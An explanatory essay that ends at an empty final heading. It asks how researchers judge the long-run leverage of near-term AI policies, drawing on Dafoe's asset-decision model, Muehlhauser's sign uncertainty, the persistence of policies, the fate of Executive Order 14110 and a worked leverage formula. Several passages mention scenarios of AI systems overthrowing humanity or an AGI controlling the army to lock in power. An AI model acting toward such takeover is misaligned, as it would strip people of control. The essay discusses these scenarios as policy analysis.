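# Which near-term AI policy actions could affect long-run risk, and how policy researchers judge their leverage

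## The question and where it came from

AI governance is the study and practice of shaping how societies develop and use artificial intelligence, through laws, institutions and norms. One of its harder questions is how to judge the policies governments are choosing now, when the gravest harms that researchers fear would come from systems that nobody has built yet. Suppose a legislator has the staff and political goodwill to push one AI measure this year. The options include a law that makes AI companies report serious incidents, tighter controls on selling advanced chips abroad, and a public research program on AI safety. Advocates of each argue that it would reduce dangers that may arrive years later, and the legislator wants to know which would reduce them most.

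Long-run risk means the chance of very large or irreversible harm from AI systems more capable than today's. The term covers loss of human control over such systems, misuse that kills large numbers of people, and extreme concentration of power. A policy lever is a government tool, such as a disclosure law or an export control, for changing how people build, sell or use AI. A policy's leverage is the change in long-run risk expected from a given amount of effort on it.

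An intermediate goal is a specific, actionable aim that someone pursues because it should reduce long-run risk. Passing the incident-reporting law is one example. A filed report makes people safer only if a regulator reads it, notices that several companies have had the same kind of failure, and gets something changed before a worse failure occurs. The law has less leverage if any of these steps is likely to fail. It also has less leverage if companies would have disclosed the same incidents anyway, because then its counterfactual effect, the difference it makes compared with what would have happened without it, is small.

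Many of the policies in dispute target frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Training takes enormous amounts of compute, the chips and data centers used to train and run models. Governments are interested in compute partly because chips, unlike ideas, are physical goods that customs officers can stop at a border. Automated AI research is the use of AI systems to develop better AI systems. If it goes far enough, each generation of models speeds up the development of the next, and the time between a warning sign and a real danger could become very short.

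### Dafoe's theory of impact

The question took much of its present shape around 2020. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who then directed Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI, wanted to explain how research could help with a technology whose form and arrival date nobody could predict. In *AI Governance* (Dafoe, 2020), he started from the fact that people who worry about advanced AI often worry about quite different things.

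In what he calls the superintelligence perspective, the danger comes from one or a few AI agents vastly more capable than humans, perhaps after a rapid burst of self-improvement. In the AI ecology perspective, it comes from a large and varied population of systems, some of them more like services or corporations, which together outperform people at strategically important tasks. These systems could displace humans without any single moment of takeover. In the general-purpose technology perspective, which is closest to how most economists think, AI is like steam power or electricity. Even mundane systems could cut labor's share of income, make repression easier, or destabilize nuclear deterrence, for example by improving satellite image analysis so that one side's weapons are easier to find.

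Which of these views someone holds affects where they should put their effort. A person who expects superintelligence soon has reason to concentrate on the few groups likely to build it, and a legislator who shares that expectation might conclude that rules for five companies cover most of the danger. Such rules do much less about structural risk, which the ecology and general-purpose views emphasize. Structural risk is harm that no single person could have averted by being more careful. Dafoe's example is the combustion engine, which contributed to urban sprawl, blitzkrieg and climate change. It is hard to name an engineer whose negligence caused these effects, or a moment when a safety test would have caught them.

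Dafoe argued for a broad portfolio of work rather than choosing one perspective. He wanted it to include attention to risk factors, which are conditions that raise the danger indirectly. He compared this to cancer, where policies against smoking can do more than investment in chemotherapy.

Dafoe calls his account of how this research becomes useful the asset-decision model. At some later point a general, a chief executive or a head of state will make an important decision, and research done beforehand supplies assets that help that person decide well. These assets include technical solutions and strategic insights, but also a shared perception of the risks, and competent advisers with the credibility and connections to be heard. Dafoe contrasts this with a "product model", in which the value of research lies in the written answer, as the value of vaccine research lies in the vaccine. He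 guesses that around 80% of the value of AI governance research comes from assets other than the written product. This is one person's estimate, and as a research director he has reason to rate such byproducts highly.

Dafoe draws on the history of attempts to put nuclear weapons under international control. H.G. Wells imagined atomic bombs in 1913, which helped the physicist Leo Szilard see early on that an arms race would follow. But when governments took up the problem in 1945 and 1946, the outcome depended on details that no one could have written into a plan: espionage, bargains over Eastern Europe, and the temperaments of Truman and Stalin. The most serious American proposal, the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, needed the technical brilliance of people like Robert Oppenheimer. General Leslie Groves nearly stopped it, and Bernard Baruch then advocated for it poorly. Dafoe concludes that any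 blueprint for controlling AI written many years ahead is almost guaranteed to fail, but that the people who tried to write it will be much better prepared.

The case supports the claim about blueprints better than the claim about people, because Oppenheimer was available in 1946 and international control still failed. Dafoe partly allows for this, since he wants experts to have the trust of those in power as well as the right knowledge.

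Dafoe was writing about research, but the model can also be applied to legislation. An incident-reporting law might prevent little harm in its first years but still give a government officials who have read several hundred reports and know whom to call. On that view, a policy's leverage comes partly from resources it creates for later decisions, such as expertise and contacts, which are hard to see from the text of the statute.

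### A funder's doubts

Luke Muehlhauser faced the same problem when he led AI governance grantmaking at Open Philanthropy, a large American funder since renamed Coefficient Giving. Shortly after the 2020 US presidential election, he described in *Our AI Governance Grantmaking So Far* the kind of success he hoped to repeat. In 1991, as the Soviet Union was collapsing, two foundations funded a task force on nuclear proliferation. One of its reports, by Ash Carter and others, reached Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, who introduced a bill that year to help the successor states secure and dismantle their arsenals. By 2013, the resulting program had eliminated more than 7,600 warheads and 926 intercontinental missiles.

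Almost everyone could agree that fewer unguarded warheads would be better, which gave Nunn and Lugar an advantage that AI policy lacks. Muehlhauser could find few AI goals he could say the same about. Tighter regulation in the United States and Europe might reduce catastrophic risk, or it might shift development toward countries with lower safety standards. Economic growth from faster AI progress might make politics less zero-sum, but the faster pace might also leave too little time for safety work. He used the term "sign uncertainty" for not knowing whether reaching a goal would lower or raise risk.

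Sign uncertainty, or uncertainty about whether a grant would do good or harm, can greatly raise the cost of each unit of expected benefit. Muehlhauser gives the example of a $1 million grant with a 60% chance of doing roughly nothing and a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit. Its expected value is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 100 = 40 units, or $25,000 per unit. If half of that 60% is instead a chance of doing 100 units of harm, the expected value drops to 0.4 × 100 − 0.3 × 100 = 10 units, and the cost per unit rises to $100,000. A funder with a fixed bar for cost-effectiveness would often decline the grant at that point, and Muehlhauser reports that Open Philanthropy often did.

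He was blunter in *A personal take on longtermist AI governance* (2021), written for readers who, like him, give great weight to effects on the far future. After hundreds of hours of discussion with veterans of the field, he found very little consensus on which intermediate goals were even net-positive. They also disagreed on more basic matters, such as whether slower AI progress would make catastrophe less likely, and he suspected that they agreed less than they had a few years earlier. Few people both shared his concerns and had the skills to work on them, and it was hard to define research questions that anyone else could usefully take on. He therefore advised people to build expertise and credibility, and to be in position for an "AI crunch time", the years when the most important decisions might be made. This advice is close to Dafoe's asset-decision model, applied to careers.

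By April 2023 he had at least partly changed his mind. In *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy*, Muehlhauser (2023) wrote of his earlier position that "much has changed since then" and listed a dozen measures he thought would help, from chip tracking to incident reporting. He did not explain what had persuaded him, though he cited a survey in which half of the responding AI experts saw a reasonable chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction.

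His standard seems to have changed with the evidence. Earlier he had looked for goals that would "clearly" improve the odds. Now he offered guesses about what would reduce risk "in expectation", and warned that none had been scrutinized enough and that many could still turn out to be harmful. He also disclosed that he sat on Anthropic's board. Such judgments were unstable. He wrote in a footnote that he had weakly favored American subsidies for chip manufacturing a year earlier, but by 2023 he weakly opposed them because they might bring dangerous systems sooner. In the same footnote, he ranked creating the ability to slow AI progress later, in the most dangerous period, above slowing it now. Meanwhile, Open Philanthropy commissioned Rethink Priorities' *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* to gather other people's views of such aims.

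### How the field divides its work

Later in 2023, the legal scholar Matthijs Maas tried to map all the research on the subject in *Advanced AI governance*, which sorts the literature into three categories by purpose. Problem-clarifying work covers how AI will develop, who will build it, and under what political conditions governments could act. Option-identifying work covers who could address the challenge and by what means. Prescriptive work sets priorities and drafts policies.

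In the middle category, key actors are those whose decisions will strongly affect how advanced AI turns out. Levers are the tools they hold, and pathways are the ways other people can get them to use those tools. In the incident-reporting case, Congress is a key actor, a statute is the lever, and a briefing for committee staff is a pathway. Maas also counts tools outside government as levers, such as a company's own safety tests or an employee walkout.

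Maas estimates that his review captured at best 70% of the relevant work, because so much of it was unpublished. He found more organized research on characterizing the problem than on drafting concrete proposals. He lists the proposals, from licensing regimes to a treaty capping compute, but doesn't compare or rank them, so a legislator could learn the options from the review without learning which to choose.

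The historical cases he collects do not settle the question of timing either. Lawyers and governments gave early attention to weather modification, deep seabed mining and self-driving cars, all of which took far longer to arrive than people expected. But a study of nearly 100 environmental disputes found that fear of regulating something harmless had often stalled action, although such false alarms were rare.

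### Why the question is pressing in December 2026

In 2021 Muehlhauser guessed that an AI crunch time, if it came this century, would most likely begin between 2025 and 2060 and last 2 to 15 years. The evidence from late 2026 points to a start near the early end of that range.

Some of the best evidence comes from METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models and had unusual access to Anthropic between August and October. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and METR tentatively attributes 80% of the speed-up to AI assistance. Different ways of analyzing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9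 times the earlier pace, and including other companies' models lowers the estimate from about 2 to 1.4. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so a legislator cannot check the conclusion. In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that its July models posed little catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

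Automation within the companies is uneven. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They succeed at 79% of checks on training runs but fail at 75% of complex coding jobs for inference, the running of finished models. Patel (2026), a podcaster, notes in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that Anthropic's model Claude "leads" more than 26% of the company's AI research and development work by its own measure, up from under 1% in February. Patel sees mathematics as a preview of what is coming in AI development. Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *AI #196* that Claude and Levent Alpöge have proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had stood since 1859. Patel argues that AI research should suit such systems even better than mathematics,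 since developers mostly care whether a new training recipe works and don't need a theory of why.

Forecasts still differ widely. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project and Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind discussed them in November with Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. Kokotajlo puts the chance of an intelligence explosion that yields AI better than any human expert before 2029 at over 50%. Erdil puts it at around 20%, with a median date of 2040 for full automation. They disagree mainly about whether better AI can keep speeding up progress with a fixed stock of chips, or whether that feedback loop soon stalls. Paul Christiano, who once led safety work at the US AI Safety Institute and recently joined OpenAI's board, told Patel in the interview *Paul Christiano* (2026) that there is a one-in-three chance that AI able to overthrow the government could exist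 within a year if nobody slows down.

A policy's leverage depends heavily on whose forecast is right. A rule that takes two years to pass and two more to enforce would come too late if Kokotajlo is right, but if full automation comes in 2040, there is time to pass the rule, see it fail and fix it. Some people inside the companies want to act before the answer is known. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules, as Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*.

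The main candidates for government action fall into five groups. Disclosure rules and government capacity are meant to let officials see and understand what developers are doing. Examples include incident reports and bodies like the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates AI models for the US Department of Commerce. Binding safety rules and liability go further by requiring precautions or making developers pay for harm. Export controls restrict who can buy advanced chips and the equipment for making them. Verification technology would let rival countries check that others are keeping to an agreement about AI, and they may not be willing to make one without it. Resilience measures, such as stronger cyber and biological defenses, aim to limit the damage when prevention fails.

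## How a policy adopted now can matter years later

A law passed this year can reduce a danger in 2032 only if the law, or something it caused, still exists then. What remains could be an office of trained people, a similar law in another country, or a stock of chips that ended up in one place rather than another. Persistence is how long a policy or its effects last. A law may still have large effects after it is repealed, or stop mattering while it is still in force.

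### Five routes to a later effect

A policy can matter years later most directly by staying in force. The European Union's legislators wanted this for the AI Act, the 2024 law that regulates AI across the bloc. For the Act to reduce a danger in 2032, legislators have to leave it in place, its wording has to cover the systems that matter by then, officials have to enforce it, and companies have to behave differently than they would have without it. Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025), in *Governing rapid technological change*, describe how the EU tried to make such laws "future-proof", partly by regulating uses and effects instead of naming particular technologies. They add that the European Commission has since proposed loosening its digital rules, in the Digital Omnibus package, as geopolitical competition has grown.

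A policy can also create an agency, data or skills that take years to build. In January 2025 the US AI Safety Institute, the government's team for assessing AI risks, had about 30 employees, according to Bloomberg Law's *Role of AI Safety Institute Uncertain After Trump Repeals EO* (2025). It had recruited computer scientists and security experts from places like Stanford and MIT. People who have tested several generations of models have a better chance of recognizing an odd result in the next one, and a government that starts hiring after a scare won't have them. Dafoe calls such resources assets because they help someone make a good decision later. For the policy to have this effect, keeping the staff and their access to models matters more than keeping the document that set up the office.

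Other governments may copy a policy. In October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required companies to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The EU then put the same kind of threshold into the AI Act, at a tenth of the level, according to the reference site Longterm Wiki. If European drafters took the idea from the order, it helped shape a law that no American president can revoke. But it is hard to show that they did, since both governments could have taken the idea from the same researchers. Most claims about precedent have this problem, because governments that share a concern may pass similar laws without copying each other.

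A policy could also change who holds power, or chips, when powerful AI arrives. Suppose an export control stops a country from buying a million advanced chips between 2026 and 2029, and a new government then repeals it. The country can start buying again at once, but if powerful AI arrives in 2030, it will probably still have fewer chips than it otherwise would. Ordinarily, such a gap would close after some years, as the country caught up and the old chips became obsolete. But in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for the research group Forethought, the philosopher William MacAskill argues that if AI sets off explosive growth in capability, even a small lead could soon become a decisive advantage. If that happened, the three-year control would still affect who holds power long after its repeal.

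Finally, a policy can act before an opportunity closes. The Nunn-Lugar program did this with Soviet weapons, some of which might have been out of reach a few years later. An AI example might be a law requiring military and police AI systems to refuse illegal orders. Before such systems exist, officials would be accepting a limit on a power that nobody has yet. Afterwards, legislators would have to persuade whoever commands the systems to give up some of that power, and that person might by then be able to refuse.

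One measure can work in several of these ways. An incident-reporting law requires companies to report incidents, gives officials data, and provides a text that other legislatures can copy. Its supporters should know which effect they are counting on so that they know what to protect. If most of the value lies in the staff who read the reports, repealing the law after ten years might do less harm than freezing hiring after one year.

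### The Collingridge dilemma

Waiting until a technology's dangers are clearer makes it harder to control. This is usually called the Collingridge dilemma, after David Collingridge, who wrote about the social control of technology around 1980. Early in a technology's life, people can still steer it but know too little about its effects to steer it well. By the time they know enough, it is hard to change because companies, customers and other laws have adapted to it. Ojanen and colleagues think AI may be the clearest case yet, since its risks are hard to forecast until people use it at scale. They also mention the "pacing problem", which is that a technology keeps changing during the several years it can take to enact a law.

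Executive Order 14110 illustrates the danger of acting early. It based its reporting threshold on training compute, a reasonable stand-in in 2023 for how dangerous a model might be. Longterm Wiki puts the training compute of OpenAI's GPT-5 at about 3 × 10²⁵ operations, though the site is machine-written and the figure needs some caution. If it is roughly right, one of the leading models of 2025 would have fallen below the threshold even with the order still in force.

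Governments can soften the dilemma with tools such as neutral legal language, supervised trials of new products, and sunset clauses, which make a law expire unless legislators renew it. Ojanen and colleagues surveyed 29 European experts on the future of AI regulation in two rounds in mid-2024. The experts largely agreed that whether regulation stays useful will depend more on implementation and enforcement than on its original scope or technical detail. This is a forecast from a small group, with only two industry respondents in the first round and one in the second, but it fits the AI Act's early history, in which pressure to loosen the rules came before the technology had outgrown them.

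The dilemma is a better argument against some early policies than against others. A detailed technical standard requires correct predictions about systems that don't exist yet. A team of evaluators mainly needs to be able to learn, although a government can still hire people with expertise in the wrong problem. A limit on who may command police AI depends less on predicting the technology than on knowing how people behave with unchecked power, and there is plenty of evidence about that.

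### A century of close votes

Until recently, people mostly guessed how long a policy victory lasts. Charities that campaign for new laws have typically assumed that a win yields about five extra years of the policy. Zach Freitas-Groff, an economist then at Stanford, measured how long these wins last and reported the results in *How Long Do Policy Changes Matter?* (2023).

Some old laws would have passed a few years later anyway, so counting how many are still in force would not have answered the question. Comparing all the proposals that passed with all those that failed would not have worked either, because those that passed were more popular on average, and more of them might be in force today even if they had lost the first vote.

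Freitas-Groff therefore looked only at close referendums. He tracked more than 800 state policies that Americans had voted on since 1900, where the result fell within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold for passing, usually 50%. A measure that won 50.4% of the vote and one that won 49.6% probably had about the same support, and rain on polling day could have reversed either result. On average, the measures that narrowly passed and those that narrowly failed should have differed only in whether they became law.

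Economists call this a regression discontinuity design. It can be shown on a graph with vote share on the horizontal axis and, on the vertical axis, the proportion of policies in force a fixed number of years later. Public support and other influences should change smoothly as the vote share rises through 50%, so a sudden jump in the proportion in force at that point is an estimate of the effect of passing the referendum.

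Passing raised the chance that a policy was in force 20, 40 and even 100 years later by over 40 percentage points, according to the abstract that the economics blog Marginal Revolution reprinted in *Persistence in policy* (2023). After a century, just under 80% of the policies that narrowly passed were in place, against just under 40% of those that narrowly failed. Many of the failed policies did pass eventually, but mostly in the first few years or decades. Freitas-Groff concludes that the usual five-year assumption is too low by more than a factor of ten.

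The 40-point figure is the effect of getting an existing referendum just enough votes to pass, when its backers might have tried again after a defeat. A campaign that nobody else would run should have a larger effect. Freitas-Groff estimates it at around 60 points, on the fairly strong assumption that winning matters as much on the first attempt as on later ones. For policies with support above 55%, a simulation he added to a later version of the paper shows about 25% less persistence after a century, because popular policies tend to pass eventually.

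His explanation is that a proposal reaches the ballot when interest in it is unusually high. Interest then returns to its normal level, and few people care enough to repeal what passed or revive what failed. He found no evidence that voters changed their minds after living with a policy, or that adopting a policy built support for it. The lasting policies were not just trivial ones, since neither his own ratings of importance nor official forecasts of fiscal impact predicted how long the effect would last. But policies that affected more people directly, or had received more news coverage before the campaign, persisted less.

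Persistence also seems weaker for policies that politicians can adjust by degree. In taxes and in legislation before Congress, Freitas-Groff found signs that defeated proposals often returned in a weaker form. A failed 2% tax increase may come back as a 1% increase, whereas it is harder to pass half of a ban. He guesses that federal regulations are somewhat similar.

In *The aftermath of ballot box success and failure*, Pearson-Merkowitz and colleagues (2023) applied the same method to local votes on preserving land and concluded that voters often reverse an initial defeat. Places where a measure barely failed went on to hold about 0.5 more referendums, and pass about 0.28 more, than places where one barely passed. This is compatible with Freitas-Groff's finding that nearly 40% of defeated policies are eventually in place, but it suggests that persistence varies with how keen backers are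 to try again.

### What carries over to AI law

AI policies may need to last for much less than a century. If the most dangerous systems arrive within ten years, the relevant part of Freitas-Groff's graph is the beginning, when few of the policies that narrowly failed have since been adopted and the gap between them and the policies that narrowly passed is widest. A legislator who wins a close vote on incident reporting in 2027 has some reason to expect that the law will still be in force in 2035, and that a defeat would have meant no such law for much of that time. John Halstead, who has evaluated policy campaigns for effectiveness, pointed out in reply to Freitas-Groff that bad policy would also persist for a long time.

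The study's explanation, that laws lasted because the public lost interest in them, applies less well to AI. People are unlikely to lose interest in AI over the next ten years, and the companies that an AI law regulates have money and strong reasons to keep the debate going. Legislators can also weaken much of AI policy without repealing it, by raising a compute threshold, shrinking a fine or lengthening a reporting deadline. An obscure provision, such as a budget line for testing equipment, would probably behave more like the policies in the study than a prominent safety law would.

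A policy can also remain in force without having any effect. Freitas-Groff recorded whether a policy, or some version of it, was in place, but he did not measure whether it still achieved anything. He warned that a technology like transformative AI could make a policy irrelevant long before anyone repealed it. He also had too few examples of any one kind of law to say whether the results differ between policy areas. Congress can override all state AI laws with one federal statute, a threat that state referendums on most subjects do not face.

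### What survived of Executive Order 14110

Biden's executive order on AI lasted about 15 months. By Longterm Wiki's count, it placed about 150 requirements on more than 50 federal bodies. Frazier (2025) explains in *Trump Rescinds Biden AI Executive Order* that many of its core provisions aimed to reduce risk. Donald Trump promised during his campaign to rescind the order and did so when he returned to office in January 2025.

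A president can generally revoke any earlier president's executive order, as the Congressional Research Service explains in its guide *Executive Orders*. But *Executive action that lasts* covers nearly 6,500 orders issued between 1937 and January 2021, and about three-quarters were never revoked. Orders last better when they have consequences that a signature can't undo, such as moving property or setting land aside. Later presidents revoked 21% of these orders, compared with 30% of others.

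One case in that study shows how a policy's effects can last after it is revoked. In 2015 President Obama recalled certain military equipment from local police forces, including tracked armored vehicles and grenade launchers. Trump revoked the order in 2017. By then the police had returned the equipment, the Defense Department had scrapped much of it, and soldiers in Michigan had blown up the old vehicles for target practice, so the revocation made no practical difference to what the police had.

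Executive Order 14110 had few lasting effects because it consisted largely of ongoing instructions to companies and agencies, which were easy to stop. Frontier developers' duty to report to the government lapsed, according to AI Law Wiki's entry on Executive Order 14179, which Trump issued in its place. The new order also gave the White House budget office 60 days to revise two memos on how agencies buy and use AI, the law firm Mintz (2025) reported. The memos had required agencies to identify uses of AI that affected safety or civil rights. The budget office issued replacements in April 2025, so federal agencies still had AI rules, now set by the Trump administration.

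The National Institute of Standards and Technology continued with its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide first published before Biden's order. A pilot program giving researchers access to computing power lost its founding document, but the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation expected the pilot's existing projects to run to their planned end in January 2026.

The AI Safety Institute also survived, in altered form. The Conference Board's *Rescinding AI Safety Executive Order* points out that the Biden administration had set it up on the same day as the order but on a separate legal foundation, so revoking the order did not abolish it. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it CAISI and shifted its mission from safety toward innovation. It has been unstable since. Collins (2026) reports in *Trump’s head of AI safety agency just resigned* that its director,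 Chris Fall, resigned in July 2026 after three months, with no reason given.

Part of the old policy came back in June 2026, when Trump signed an order asking companies to voluntarily give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release (Cameron, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, 2026). Officials finalized a framework for the tests in August but did not publish it (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). They later refused to release key documents about the framework, despite an agreement with a nonprofit that had sued to get them (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*). Outsiders therefore can't tell how close the new testing is to the old.

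Someone who believes in building institutions early could see this as a success, because the team outlasted the rule and the government had experienced evaluators when it wanted them again. But testing returned under a president who had scrapped the earlier order, which suggests that any administration would have moved toward it as models became more capable. In that case, Biden's order brought testing forward by a couple of years and had little effect after that. The public record does not settle which account is closer to the truth, though knowing how many of the original 30 staff were still there in June 2026 would help.

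### Do the effects wash out?

People who care about the very long term often object that the effects of almost any action fade over centuries, because wars, inventions and new generations keep changing the world until it looks much as it would have without that action. They usually make an exception for human extinction, which nothing later can reverse. On this view, a policy that improves how people govern AI can matter forever only if it also prevents extinction.

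In his reply, *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill first argues that the exception is less clear-cut than it seems. AI systems that overthrew humanity would probably build a civilization of their own, so the future would not be empty. Anyone who thinks AI takeover is bad in the long run is therefore already judging one kind of future civilization to be worse than another. MacAskill sees no strong reason to make that judgment but refuse to ask whether, say, American or Chinese dominance would lead to a better future.

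He then sets out three conditions that some effects must meet to answer the objection. They must be path-dependent, meaning they could easily have gone another way. They must last for a meaningful fraction of civilization's lifetime. And they must change the expected value of the future in a direction that people can predict.

The clearest candidates are cases of lock-in. MacAskill takes his definition of the term from *AGI and Lock-in* by Lukas Finnveden, C. Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, where AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people across most kinds of mental work. A feature of the world is locked in at a certain time if there was notable uncertainty before then about how it would turn out in the long run, and far fewer outcomes still have more than a trivial probability afterward. Change can continue after lock-in. For example, if one country came to dominate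 the world after building superintelligent AI, its government might change many times, but the range of likely futures would already have narrowed.

Few things in history have lasted that long, but MacAskill thinks this is weak evidence about the future, because an unpredictable period can still end in a stable state, as a roulette ball settles into one slot. Past rulers lost control because they died, couldn't choose their successors' values, or were overtaken by rivals or new inventions. Advanced AI could remove these limits. A dominant power might write a constitution, train an AGI to enforce it, and give the AGI control of the army and police. It could store copies of the AGI in several places and periodically reload the original to check that later versions had not drifted.

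A government could gain permanent control in stages, using 10 years of secure power to secure the next 20, and then the next 40. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity", and it means that the point of no return could come well before the technology for lasting control exists. He suggests that the American founders may turn out to have done something similar, if the United States builds superintelligence first and writes the founders' liberal ideas into the institutions that follow.

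This is a good answer to the claim that only extinction can last, but it gives much less support to any particular statute. Even if the world will eventually settle into some lasting state, a given statute may not change which one, and it is harder still to know which one the statute would favor. MacAskill's third condition, predictable direction, also troubled Muehlhauser, who found few AI goals he was confident would help. The founders are a doubtful guide because they were chosen with hindsight. Many other people have written constitutions that collapsed, and nobody in 1787 could have planned for superintelligence.

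The reply most strongly supports policies that affect who controls the most powerful systems, because the mechanisms MacAskill describes work through concentrated power. A limit on how a president may use military AI directly affects whether one person could entrench themselves. An incident-reporting law has a less direct effect, because it helps only if a report happens to expose such an attempt in time. Safety policy can also make entrenchment easier. MacAskill notes that governments may adopt widespread surveillance to guard against new weapons, which would also help those in power stay there.

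Most AI policies can affect long-run risk without lasting for centuries, as long as the policy or something it created is still in place when it is needed. For example, if an incident-reporting law helps prevent an irreversible catastrophe in 2031, the benefit remains even if Congress repeals the law in 2032. But if Congress repeals it in 2030 and nothing it created remains, the law can't help prevent the catastrophe.

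## Estimating a policy's effect on long-run risk

A law can help prevent a catastrophe only if it passes, still works when the danger comes, and changes how the danger turns out. A legislator choosing between several measures can put a number on each of these steps and multiply them:

leverage = (rise in the chance of adoption due to the effort) × (chance the policy is in force and enforced when it matters) × (risk without the policy − risk with it)

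The rise in the chance of adoption measures the effect of the legislator's effort, regardless of the policy's merits. If an incident-reporting law has a 60% chance of passing anyway and a 70% chance with the legislator's help, the effort adds 10 percentage points. Adoption counts only if it comes in time to address the danger, so helping to pass a law that Congress would have passed a year later anyway usually achieves little. The chance of being in force assumes the policy is adopted and accounts for repeal, lax enforcement, and wording that no longer covers the systems that matter. The difference in risk compares two futures that are alike except that the policy is working in only one of them, and it is negative if the policy raises the risk.

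These numbers may all depend on circumstances, such as how soon dangerous systems arrive. If they do, the legislator has to calculate the product for each scenario, weight it by the scenario's probability, and add up the results.

### A worked comparison

Every number in this example is invented. Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe is 5% if nothing changes, and the legislator can spend the year on one of three projects.

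The first is a disclosure law, which would cut the risk from 5% to 4.95%. The second is preparation for a treaty limiting dangerous AI development, such as working out inspection methods and training negotiators. Preparation would raise the chance of a treaty by one percentage point, and a working treaty would cut the risk from 5% to 3.5%.

The third is a control on chip exports. It has a 55% chance of cutting the risk by 0.5 points, perhaps by slowing a reckless rival, and a 45% chance of raising it by 0.4 points, perhaps by driving that rival to build a chip industry that no later agreement could cover. The expected cut is 0.55 × 0.5 − 0.45 × 0.4 = 0.095 points.

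| Project | Rise in chance of adoption | Chance in force when it matters | Expected cut in risk if in force | Leverage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Disclosure law | 10 points | 60% | 0.05 points | 0.003 points |
| Treaty preparation | 1 point | 50% | 1.5 points | 0.0075 points |
| Chip control | 10 points | 70% | 0.095 points | about 0.0067 points |

Treaty preparation has more estimated leverage than the disclosure law, even though it has only a 1% chance of making the difference to whether there is a treaty. The ranking depends on that 1%, which nobody could measure. If preparation raised the chance of a treaty by 0.3 percentage points instead of 1, its leverage would be 0.00225 percentage points, less than the disclosure law's.

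The chip control has nearly the same leverage as treaty preparation, but a modest drop in the estimated chance that it helps would make its expected effect harmful. If that chance is 40% instead of 55%, the expected cut becomes 0.4 × 0.5 − 0.6 × 0.4 = −0.04 points, and the leverage is about −0.0028 points. The break-even chance is about 44%. A legislator who can't tell whether the chance is 40% or 55% doesn't know whether to campaign for the control or against it, which is what Muehlhauser meant by sign uncertainty. The calculation also gives equal weight to possible gains and losses of the same size, and some people would give the losses more.

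The table multiplies averages, which can mislead when the numbers are correlated. Suppose dangerous systems are equally likely to arrive early or late, and a treaty has a 10% chance of being in force in the early case and 90% in the late one, which averages 50%. If the treaty would cut risk by 0.5 points in the early case and 2.5 in the late one, the average cut is still 1.5 points, but the leverage rises to 0.0115 points because the treaty cuts risk most when it is most likely to be in force. If the two cuts are swapped, the averages stay the same but the leverage falls to 0.0035 points.

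### Two related frameworks

The best-known method for comparing causes uses importance, tractability and neglectedness. A precise version appears in 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, a guide from a careers-advice organization that calls the same factors scale, solvability and neglectedness. Scale is how much good it would do to solve the whole problem. Solvability is the fraction of the problem that people would solve by doubling the resources devoted to it. Neglectedness depends on how many resources already go to the problem, since an extra dollar is a larger percentage increase when there are few. Multiplying the three factors gives the good done per extra dollar:

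(good done ÷ % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved ÷ % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources ÷ extra dollar)

The framework suits broad questions, such as whether to work on AI or pandemics. For a single policy, tractability means how far extra effort raises the chance that a government adopts it and carries it out, which the leverage formula splits into separate steps. Neglectedness is less useful here. 80,000 Hours expects diminishing returns in most areas, because people take the best opportunities first. But a bill that needs fifty-one votes doesn't pass with forty, and working on one that is a single vote short may be an excellent use of effort even if many lobbyists are already working on it.

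The same guide scores problems on a scale where two extra points mean ten times the impact, and it treats a difference of three points or less, roughly thirtyfold, as a close call. By that standard the three invented projects are tied, since the best has only 2.5 times the leverage of the worst. The standard is meant for whole problems, and comparisons of similar policies could be somewhat more precise, but probably not precise enough to make a 2.5-fold difference between guesses reliable.

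A second framework considers how long a change lasts. In *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework*, MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder (2022) define significance as the average value that a state of affairs adds per unit of time, and persistence as how long it lasts. Contingency is the share of that time that is due to a particular event or decision. *Visualizations of the significance* (Jakob, 2022) illustrates the terms with choices facing the city of Oslo. Free flu vaccines and snow sculptures both matter for one winter, but the vaccines have more significance, while stone sculptures have more persistence than snow ones.

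Suppose a reporting law lasts 20 years, but Congress would have passed it five years later anyway. Its contingency is 5 ÷ 20, or 25%, and passing it early is worth the law's significance × 20 years × 25%, which is five years of benefit. This method works well for a law that does about the same good each year, but badly for one meant to prevent a single catastrophe. If the five extra years run from 2027 to 2032, they could be worth a great deal if the danger comes in 2030, but almost nothing if it comes in 2040, when the law would have existed anyway. The leverage formula therefore uses the moment of danger instead of the total duration. MacAskill and colleagues accept that different situations call for different methods, and they show how to combine theirs with importance, tractability and neglectedness.

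Researchers disagree about how to account for persistence in a cost-effectiveness model. After Freitas-Groff challenged the usual five-year assumption, Vasco Grilo replied that evaluators may choose a short period because they expect the benefits to fade. In that case, lengthening the period without lowering the yearly benefit would overstate the total benefit. Freitas-Groff agreed that the period and the yearly benefit are linked, but still thought 50 to 100 years was more realistic for most issues.

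### The price of reducing risk

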